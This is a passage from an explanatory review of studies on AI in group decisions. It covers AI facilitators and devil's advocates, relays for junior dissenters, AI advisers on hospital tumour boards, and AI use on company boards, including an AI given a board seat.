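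When everyone can see the facilitator's messages, members can correct them. In the hiring experiment, groups with private and shared facilitators were equally accurate, but people rated the shared one higher on seven of eight questions. Some people with private facilitators disliked not knowing what the others had been told.

Members may still miss a small, consistent bias, because each summary can look reasonable on its own. The charity study needed about 75 groups per condition to detect one. A committee that meets monthly would take more than six years to meet that many times, and it would rarely decide the same question twice. The committee can more easily ask members to write down their preferences before the discussion, then check whether the AI's summary represents each preference fairly.

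## Experiments with an AI that argues against the group or its adviser

A committee that worries about agreeing too easily can appoint a member as devil's advocate, but people in this role often argue unconvincingly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that they may also end up disliked or isolated.

Weak arguments are only part of the problem with devil's advocates. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant favoured low compensation in a case and learned that two others agreed. In some versions, another person, B, argued for high compensation. B's arguments were scripted, and these versions differed only in whether B believed them or the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

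In an earlier comparison of this kind, a devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether the advocate's real opinion mattered. Some participants knew that the advocate held the assigned position, some knew that the advocate didn't, and some didn't know either way. People produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with any of these advocates. Even an advocate who agreed with the assigned position did worse, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the objection. An interview on research into dissent, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, suggests this is because people can't have a real argument with someone who is pretending.

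An AI devil's advocate spares colleagues the social strain of arguing against the group, but it may be no more sincere than a person assigned the role. Chiang and colleagues hoped that an LLM would offer genuine opposing views, but they told it which side to oppose. They also told participants that a devil's advocate would join the chat, and used a red skull as its picture. If people discount an objection because someone assigned it, a more eloquent model won't fully fix that. An AI that used the evidence to reach a different answer, as the dissenting advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels did, is closer to a sincere dissenter. Researchers could repeat the compensation experiment with an AI as person B, varying only whether people think it chose its own side.

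### Arguing against the adviser or the majority

Groups tend to follow a risk score even when it is wrong, so Chiang and colleagues tried having the devil's advocate argue against the score as well as against the majority. In their criminal-risk experiment, 350 people in 120 groups, mostly of three, made their own predictions before seeing those of an adviser called RiskComp.

The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a blind spot by excluding Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier non-juvenile crimes from its training data. It was right 66% of the time overall but 48% of the time on these defendants. RiskComp was right on 75% of the practice cases, which included none of these defendants. Each group then judged eight defendants from a pool of 32, and RiskComp was right about 18 of the 32 (56%). Participants had therefore learned to trust RiskComp before its accuracy fell, and they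 were not warned about the drop.

The advocates all ran on GPT-3.5. Some posted three short challenges at the start and then posted nothing more. The others read every message and, if a member gave a reason for the position being challenged, questioned that reason in a sentence or two.

| Argued against | When it spoke | Groups | Result, compared with 24 groups without an advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
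| Adviser | Throughout | 28 | More accurate (p = 0.047) |
| Adviser | At the start only | 28 | Possibly followed correct advice more (p = 0.062) |
| Majority | Throughout | 17 | No significant difference |
| Majority | At the start only | 23 | No significant difference |

On a yes-or-no question, higher accuracy means more appropriate reliance, since a group is right when it follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice. The interactive advocate against the adviser produced a gain of 0.135 standard deviations, which on a right-or-wrong outcome is at most roughly seven percentage points, or about half a case out of eight. The evidence is also fragile, because this result only just passed the 5% threshold and was one of 12 comparisons (four advocates on three main measures).

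The advocates were meant to reduce reliance on wrong advice by challenging the adviser, but none did so significantly. The improvement came mainly in cases involving the kinds of defendant that RiskComp had trained on. Chiang and colleagues point out that the advocate had only RiskComp's prediction, so it could not detect when a case fell into RiskComp's blind spot. They suggest giving it information about RiskComp's training data.

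Another odd result is that groups may have followed correct advice more after three challenges to it. If they did, weak objections may have reassured people that the advice was sound, much as human devil's advocates led people to bolster their own views.

### Why the target mattered

Chiang and colleagues think the advocates against the majority may have argued unconvincingly or made members less confident and less willing to talk. Another possible explanation is the experiment's design. When the majority's first answer matched RiskComp's, both kinds of advocate argued against the same answer. They took opposite sides only when the majority and RiskComp disagreed, and the advocate against the majority then argued for RiskComp's answer. RiskComp was right on only 56% of the pool, so winning those arguments would have improved accuracy little.

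Besides objecting, the interactive advocates sometimes invited particular members to speak, and in one chat an advocate pointed out that a defendant was 21 and not a juvenile. Groups whose interactive advocate opposed the adviser wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from correcting mistakes and keeping people talking, which a facilitator could do without taking a side. The experiment by Córdova and colleagues can't separate these effects either, because its facilitator did two other things besides offering counterarguments.

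The interactive advocate that argued against the adviser was the only version that helped, and groups that had it were the most accurate. Yet their members rated their performance at 4.11 on a five-point scale, the lowest of any condition. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful (3.82 compared with 4.41) and less precise (3.94 compared with 4.39) than members of groups without an advocate did. Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the discomfort of constant argument.

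Some of the discomfort probably came from the model, GPT-3.5, which repeated itself and asked about facts that weren't in the files. One group decided to "let the devil dance by its own". GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model should make fewer of these mistakes. It would also argue better against correct advice.

### The cost of challenging good advice

An advocate that always opposes the adviser will attack correct advice as well as wrong advice. If it makes a group ten percentage points less likely to follow the adviser in both cases, the change in the group's accuracy depends on how often the adviser is right.

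| Adviser's accuracy | Gain from rejecting wrong advice | Loss from rejecting correct advice | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 5.2 points | 4.8 points | +0.4 points |
| 66% | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | −3.2 points |
| 90% | 1.0 point | 9.0 points | −8.0 points |

If the adviser is right 66% of the time, the advocate must reduce over-reliance by nearly twice as many percentage points as it increases under-reliance, or the group's accuracy will fall. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the ratio must be nine to one. This is possible if objections to wrong advice are easier to support with facts than objections to right advice, because members who listen to the reasons will then be persuaded more often when the advice is wrong. But the more accurate the adviser, the better the group must be at telling good objections from bad ones. A committee with a highly accurate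 adviser would do better to use the advocate only for some cases, such as those unlike the ones the adviser learned from.

### A junior member among seniors

In Chiang's groups everyone had equal standing. Dissent is harder for someone whose colleagues control their pay, and an AI that objects might make it easier. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested this with 48 Koreans in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers promised the seniors 20,000 won each and the junior 15,000, and let the seniors decide whether the junior deserved another 5,000. (Everyone received 20,000 in the end.)

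Each group had two 20-minute text discussions, one about whom to promote and one about which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions stressed stability and steered them towards a safe option, while the junior's called for a bold choice. In one of the two discussions, GPT-4o worked out the emerging consensus after about every eight messages and gently questioned it.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Juniors, no AI | Juniors, with AI | Seniors, no AI | Seniors, with AI |
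|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 3.67 | 4.08 | 5.94 | 6.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.92 | 4.68 | 5.50 | 5.84 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 4.08 | 4.96 | 5.72 | 6.19 |

Both kinds of satisfaction rose significantly for juniors and seniors alike. Psychological safety did not rise significantly, but with 12 juniors the experiment could detect only a large change.

The evidence that juniors voiced more of their opinions comes only from interviews. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion," and another thought the AI gave minority views a little more power. A senior found the AI a useful trigger at first but increasingly ignored it. In the team's later paper, juniors averaged 13.5 messages with this AI, compared with 15 among all juniors without one, so they don't appear to have written more. The AI may have acted a little like the partner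 who helped Asch's subjects resist a majority, but its measurable effect was on how people felt about the meeting.

### An AI that speaks for the junior

An AI's general objection may be unrelated to what a junior member of the group thinks. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system that lets a dissenter send a private message to the AI, which rewords it and posts it as its own view. The AI also posts its own counterarguments, so colleagues can't tell which of its messages came from a person. An anonymous suggestion box would still reveal that somebody disagrees.

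The team tested this relay with 24 groups in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). Each group had one discussion without an AI and one with an AI. In 12 groups the AI only made counterarguments, and the other 12 had the relay as well. Only the juniors knew about the relay. The averages for the counterargument-only groups match those in the 2025 paper, so these appear to be the same 12 groups and not a replication.

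| Juniors' averages | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Felt they influenced the outcome (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1–7) | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe, more marginalised and less influential with it than without an AI. Seniors' ratings hardly changed. Lee and colleagues present the fact that juniors typed more with the relay as greater participation. However, the juniors did not send more messages, the increase in typing was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the count may include their private messages to the AI.

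Nothing in the results suggests that the junior's view gained influence. Group decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time across the whole study, but the paper doesn't break this figure down by condition. The interviews suggest that the AI merely spoke in the junior's place. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Nobody in the group lost anything when seniors ignored the AI's own counterarguments, but when they ignored a relayed message, the junior knew that the dismissed idea was their own. One junior described feeling intimidated by this.

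Juniors also lost control over what they said when the AI reworded it. They had to wait up to eight messages for the AI to post, and one complained that it made the idea sound too formal. Another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. The AI always questioned the current consensus, so its own position shifted whenever the group's did, whereas a sincere dissenter would have kept arguing for the same option. Seniors found this shifting less credible.

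The size of the harm is uncertain. If the counterargument groups are the same in both papers, the two sets of averages imply that juniors' comfort in expressing opinions fell from 4.83 to 3.17 in the relay groups. In the other groups, it rose from 3.67 to 4.08. Some of that contrast could be due to chance, since unusually high scores tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise when measured again. The drop in the relay groups is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

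The juniors' dissent also came from their instructions, which makes them a little like devil's advocates. Someone with a sincere objection and a real job to lose might value the relay more, or might feel worse when colleagues ignored it. After the tasks, juniors privately rated the bold option at 5.96 out of 7 for the promotion and 5.00 for the contractor, well above the seniors' ratings. The paper doesn't compare those ratings with what each junior argued in the chat, so it doesn't measure suppressed dissent.

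Seniors might have paid more attention if they had known that some of the AI's messages came from a colleague. Several participants said they would have taken human messages more seriously. In a group with one junior, though, disclosing this would nearly identify the sender. A larger committee could disclose that the AI passes on members' messages and still protect the sender. Lee and colleagues also suggest letting senders approve the wording and choose when the message appears, and asking members to answer each objection before they vote.

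### Views that nobody in the room holds

If everyone in a group leans the same way, there may be no dissenter to support. Discussion can then push the group further in that direction, an effect called *group polarisation*. Members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their opinions to fit in.

Xia, Wang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested an AI that brings missing views into a discussion (*Consensus or Diversity?*, 2026). They used a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people to create profiles of typical citizens with different opinions on climate policy. During a discussion, the AI picked the profile whose view seemed most absent, introduced that citizen on a card and raised objections from their perspective, using evidence from a prepared collection of documents. The researchers compared it with an AI that summarised common ground and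 suggested compromises.

Sixteen master's students in four groups discussed two policies, one requiring homeowners to improve energy performance and one expanding offshore wind power. Each group had a 15-minute session with an AI that sought common ground and another with an AI that raised missing views. Both AIs posted a message after every two and a half minutes of discussion. With the common-ground AI, two of the four groups ended up further in the direction they had already leaned, including one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the AI that raised missing views, most groups became more moderate. Fewer individuals moved towards their group's original leaning, but no more of them moved against it, so the AI seems to have worked more by keeping people at their original positions than by persuading them to change.

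Four groups are far too few to establish either effect, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. No group talked without an AI, so the two groups that became more extreme might have done so anyway. Moderation also isn't always an improvement, because a group may become more extreme after hearing good arguments. The students didn't have to reach a decision, so the study doesn't show whether the missing views would have changed one.

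The students thought this AI was better than the consensus-seeking one at supplying new and persuasive arguments (5.17 against 3.98 on average). They saw a smaller advantage in easing the pressure to fit in (4.50 against 3.86). Xia and colleagues suspect that an invented citizen lacks the social presence of a real group member, even when its opinions come from a real survey. That fits with the seniors in Lee's groups, who found it easy to ignore an objection once they thought it came from an AI.

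## Evidence from hospitals and company boards

Students and online workers made most of the decisions in these experiments, and nobody's treatment or job depended on the outcome. Hospitals offer a tougher test. In a *tumour board*, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists meet to recommend a treatment for each cancer patient. Researchers have recorded what happened when several boards consulted an AI adviser.

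### A board that decided before seeing the AI

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 patients whose cases went to a tumour board at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany. The researchers gave each patient's file to two small language models, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, which ran on an ordinary laptop so that the data never left the hospital. The board's 8 to 12 members discussed each patient as usual, without knowing in advance which cases the models had processed. After agreeing on a recommendation, the members saw the models' advice and could revise their recommendation.

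The board revised its recommendation for one of 17 patients (6%). Gemma had flagged a secondary finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a note about the missing examination. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 29%.

An ethics committee had insisted on this order so that the models would not drive the decision. It allowed the board to change its answer only if a model raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged. These safeguards make the low change rate hard to interpret. The advice may have been poor, or the members may have been following the rule on changes. They may also have become attached to their own answer, as some laboratory teams did when advice came late.

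Much of the advice was poor. In anonymous questionnaires, members judged it potentially hazardous to the patient in 27% of ratings for Gemma (25 of 93) and 17% for gpt-oss (14 of 83). Several members rated the same advice, so these are shares of ratings, not of patients. The models sometimes mistook a biopsy for surgery to remove the tumour, or ignored earlier radiotherapy. One invented a disease called "pulmocarcinoma". The lower figure for gpt-oss may partly reflect the seven patients for whom it asked for more tests and gave no clear treatment. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so these rates are a poor guide to the advice a board could get today.

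Members also said in 30% of ratings for Gemma and 23% for gpt-oss that the advice could improve the board's decision, yet the board changed only one recommendation. Some members may have seen merit in a suggestion but not pressed it. The questionnaire covered their opinions of the models' advice, not whether they privately disagreed with the board, so it can't show whether anyone held back dissent.

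### A thousand cases and 136 changes

*The Role of AI with Tumor Boards* (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2019) gives a larger figure, stating that clinicians changed 13.6% of their decisions in 1,000 tumour board cases after reviewing information from an AI. The article's author worked for IBM Watson Health, and the AI, which the article does not name, was IBM's Watson for Oncology. The figure comes from *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference abstract by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues. The team declared no financial relationships, although the abstract lists one member as retired from IBM Research.

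The cases came from a cancer centre in Bangalore, India, between 2016 and 2018. As in Mainz, the board decided first. It then saw Watson's recommendation and the supporting evidence, and changed its decision in 136 cases. The board attributed 55% of these changes to evidence for newer treatments, 30% to an option better suited to the patient, and 15% to new insights from patient data and clinical experience.

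Somashekhar and colleagues call the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", which treats every change as an improvement. If the new treatment was better in 100 of the 136 cases and worse in 36, the changes would have produced a net gain for patients in 64 cases. If those numbers were reversed, there would have been a net loss in 64 cases, but the change rate would still be 13.6%.

The rate also doesn't show whether the board deferred to Watson or was persuaded by its evidence. A board that checked the evidence carefully and one that assumed Watson was right could both make 136 changes. Both would make better decisions by changing if Watson was usually right. The board's reasons don't show which happened, because members gave them after changing their minds, and a newer treatment isn't always better.

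The board might have made some of the changes without Watson, just because it looked at the cases again. An earlier study at the same centre suggests that this effect can be large. According to OncLive's *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*, the board reviewed past decisions that had differed from Watson's and changed 63% of them. The Hospitalist describes that review as blinded, which presumably means that the board didn't see Watson's answers. Some of the original decisions were up to three years old, so new treatments may explain many of the changes. The board should change far fewer decisions when it reconsiders them within minutes, but the 1,000-case study had no cases that the board reconsidered without Watson.

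The abstract's numbers are also hard to reconcile. The abstract reports that the board and Watson agreed in 92% of cases, which leaves 80 disagreements, fewer than the 136 changes. The 92% may describe agreement after the changes. In that case, if every change was towards Watson, the board originally agreed with it about 78% of the time. Alternatively, the board may sometimes have switched between two treatments that Watson considered acceptable.

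### Whether a change is an improvement

*Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer* reports that when tumour boards changed a decision after using a program built from treatment guidelines, the new decision was better in 75% of cases. If the same share applied in Bangalore, 102 of the 136 changes would have been improvements. The 75% figure depends on how researchers define "better", because a program that applies guidelines will look good if they use the same guidelines to judge it.

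In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a study of Watson's effect on individual doctors, breast cancer specialists changed 6.4% of their preferred treatments after seeing Watson's advice, while oncologists who specialised in other cancers changed about 39%. Among the non-specialists, the share of choices in Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" categories rose from 75.5% to 95.3%. Their decisions may have improved, since they had more to learn, but the increase doesn't show this, because a doctor who copied Watson without thinking would score 100%.

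The gap between specialists and others matters for tumour boards because only one or two members may know a particular disease well. If the other members move towards the AI's recommendation more readily, a specialist who disagrees with it may soon face several colleagues who agree with it.

Comparing decisions with and without a program gives better evidence of influence than a change rate does. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists one such comparison, in which breast cancer boards agreed with the program OncoDoc2 in 72.9% of cases without its help and 93.4% with it. If the two sets of cases were similar, the program raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, a large effect on what boards decide. The comparison doesn't show whether patients did better.

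Many other hospital studies measure only how often the AI and the board agree. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies of 2,463 patients that compared Watson's treatment plans with those of tumour boards. Newer studies make the same comparison with ChatGPT, including one of 106 cases in Hyderabad, described in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, and one of 100 patients in *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*. High agreement can't show how a board would respond when the AI disagrees with it, though it may make the AI seem a safe adviser.

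### A simulation with and without the AI

*User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support* (Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated meetings of colorectal cancer boards at four centres in Denmark and Norway. The boards discussed the same 24 past patients, making 96 decisions in all. A machine-learning model called AID-SURG had placed each patient in one of four groups by their risk of dying within a year of surgery. For each patient, two boards saw the model's risk group and two did not. The researchers also varied whether boards read ordinary referral notes or used MDT+, an application that presents every patient's details in the same layout.

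Each board assigned its own risk group. The paper's results for individual patients show how often this matched the model's.

| | Model's risk group hidden | Model's risk group shown |
|---|---|---|
| Referral notes | 21 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| MDT+ | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

Boards matched the model in 41 of 48 decisions when they couldn't see its answer and in 36 of 48 when they could. The difference could easily be chance, but if boards had been copying the model, they should have matched it more often when they could see its answer. Local habits seem to have had more effect on treatment. For each of two patients, the same two centres recommended surgery and the other two recommended immunotherapy, whichever tools they had.

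Clinicians still worried about becoming dependent on the model. One said that "the likelihood of questioning the model may decrease over time". Another feared that surgeons would be too cautious with patients labelled high-risk. In one meeting, members were debating whether to operate on a woman in the highest risk group when a surgeon exclaimed, "But she is bleeding!" The tumour was causing the blood loss that made her so frail, and most of the team came to see surgery as a way to help her. The objection redirected the discussion, but it may not be an example of resistance to an AI, because a colleague recalled it happening in the first simulation, which by design didn't use the model.

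Ismail Gögenur, one of the researchers, founded the company that sells MDT+ and owns shares in it. This is a reason to be cautious about the clinicians' favourable opinions, especially as the first author trained them to use the tools and interviewed them afterwards. The conflict of interest matters less for the risk-group results, which do little to favour the product. All the patients had undergone surgery at least a year earlier, so the researchers could have checked whether the boards or the model better predicted who would survive the year. The paper compares the boards only with the model, and a sample of 24 patients would probably have included too few deaths to settle the question.

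### Before and during the meeting

An AI can also influence a tumour board by preparing the case. In *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration*, Li, Hall and colleagues (2026) had 16 oncologists prepare cases with Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, and its specialised team of AI agents, Healthcare Agent Orchestrator. Microsoft's research site lists the study among its publications. The oncologists were sceptical of the treatments the systems recommended but often trusted the systems' summaries too much. Links to sources and records of the agents' steps didn't correct this overconfidence.

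Misplaced trust in summaries could do more harm on a committee than misplaced trust in recommendations, because members can argue with a recommendation but may never learn about a fact that a summary left out. The study tested oncologists individually, so it doesn't show how often a board would catch such an omission.

In *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, junior oncologists at the Mayo Clinic took about 14 minutes less per patient to review the specialised system's summaries than to write their own, though some may already have known the cases. A doctor who writes a summary has to read the file, and may use some of that time to form an independent judgment.

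Other clinicians see the AI's answers during the meeting. Kewan, Lee and Van Doren (2026), in *Prospective Evaluation of Large Language Model Integration*, showed output from ChatGPT and a medical system called OpenEvidence during eight case conferences on blood disorders at Yale. Of the 25 people who answered a survey, 21 found the AI at least somewhat valuable. Most liked its references and alternative diagnoses, but about half said its treatment suggestions sometimes didn't fit the patient. The survey measured opinions of the AI, not its effect on diagnoses, so it can't show whether the output broadened the discussion or anchored it to the AI's answers.

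Some hospitals already use language models without waiting for better evidence. In CancerNetwork's *How Is AI Already Being Used in Blood Cancer Tumor Boards*, a clinician describes using them in real tumour boards, for example to find out what is known about a patient who needed a stem cell transplant and also had early breast cancer.

### AI in the boardroom

The evidence from company boards comes mainly from interviews and surveys. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that directors use AI to summarise board papers, tidy up minutes and prepare questions, often without a formal policy. Some executives rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues. Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 share index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors and executives reportedly use it to plan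 agendas, analyse issues before meetings and reduce bias.

Boards also use AI to argue against proposals. One chief executive has it play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal. Like the devil's advocates in the laboratory, this AI will oppose good deals as well as bad ones.

Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, as Chiang's groups sometimes did with a risk score. Company boards usually leave this to the chair, who can be asked to justify the choice and is legally responsible for it. An AI has no legal responsibility, so the directors would be answerable for a decision that half of them opposed.

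Birchall cites a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards. In it, 49% of directors said that their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. The Global Recruiter's *AI puts Board decision-making under pressure* (2026) apparently describes the same survey. It reports that respondents came from companies with a turnover above £50 million in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, and that 40% expected little or no change in how boards operate over the next five years. Neither figure measures how often boards use AI or follow its advice. Most of the people Birchall interviewed also sell software or services to boards, so they may hear mainly from the keenest users.

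### An AI with a board seat

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) was an independent member of its board of directors with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, it uses a Kazakh language model, and its first meeting covered the fund's nine-month results and large infrastructure projects.

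Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive says SKAI "voted on all the items" at that meeting. But Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, so the legal standing of those votes is in dispute. SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

The dispute could affect the board's decisions as well as SKAI's seat. Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* explains that a director who missed a meeting or voted against a decision can challenge the decision in court if the board broke the required procedures. A shareholder can also sue if an unlawful decision harms the shareholder or the company. The fund's only shareholder appointed SKAI, so a dissenting director seems more likely to sue.

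SKAI can also vote without influencing the decision. If every human director supported a proposal, SKAI's vote changed nothing, whatever its legal status. To show that SKAI affected a decision, the fund would need to publish how each member voted and whether anyone changed position after seeing SKAI's analysis. SKAI's information about past decisions could help directors spot inconsistencies, but it could also lead SKAI to repeat the board's mistakes.

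Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, told Fortune that he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but called this "very uncommon". He also worried that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors relied on a tool that few of them understood.

### What field studies would need to record

The main studies of tumour boards each lack something needed to measure an AI's influence and judge whether it helped.

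| | Comparison without AI | Judgment recorded before the AI's advice | Independent check of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhr and colleagues | No | The board's, not each member's | No |
| Somashekhar and colleagues | No | The board's, not each member's | No |
| Bräuner and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Kewan and colleagues | No | No | No |

A hospital could fill these gaps without letting an AI determine anyone's treatment. The board would decide every case first, as in Mainz, and then reconsider it. It would see the AI's advice before reconsidering a random half of the cases, and would reconsider the rest without it. If the board changed 68 of 500 decisions with the advice and 25 of 500 without it, the advice would account for about 43 of the 68 changes. A study of 17 patients is far too small for this comparison.

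Each member would also privately record their preference before the discussion, after it, and after seeing the AI's advice. The hospital could then separate the AI's influence from the discussion's and detect suppressed dissent.

Determining which recommendation was right is harder, because a patient's survival takes years to observe and shows only the outcome of the treatment they received. Outside specialists could instead compare the board's first and final recommendations without knowing which came first or whether an AI was involved. They should be able to rate both as acceptable, since many patients have more than one reasonable treatment. Repeating the study after a year of regular use could also test the Nordic clinicians' fear that people gradually stop questioning the model.

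Company boards would find this much harder to copy because they make fewer comparable decisions and keep many of them confidential. A board that rejects an acquisition also never sees how it would have turned out.
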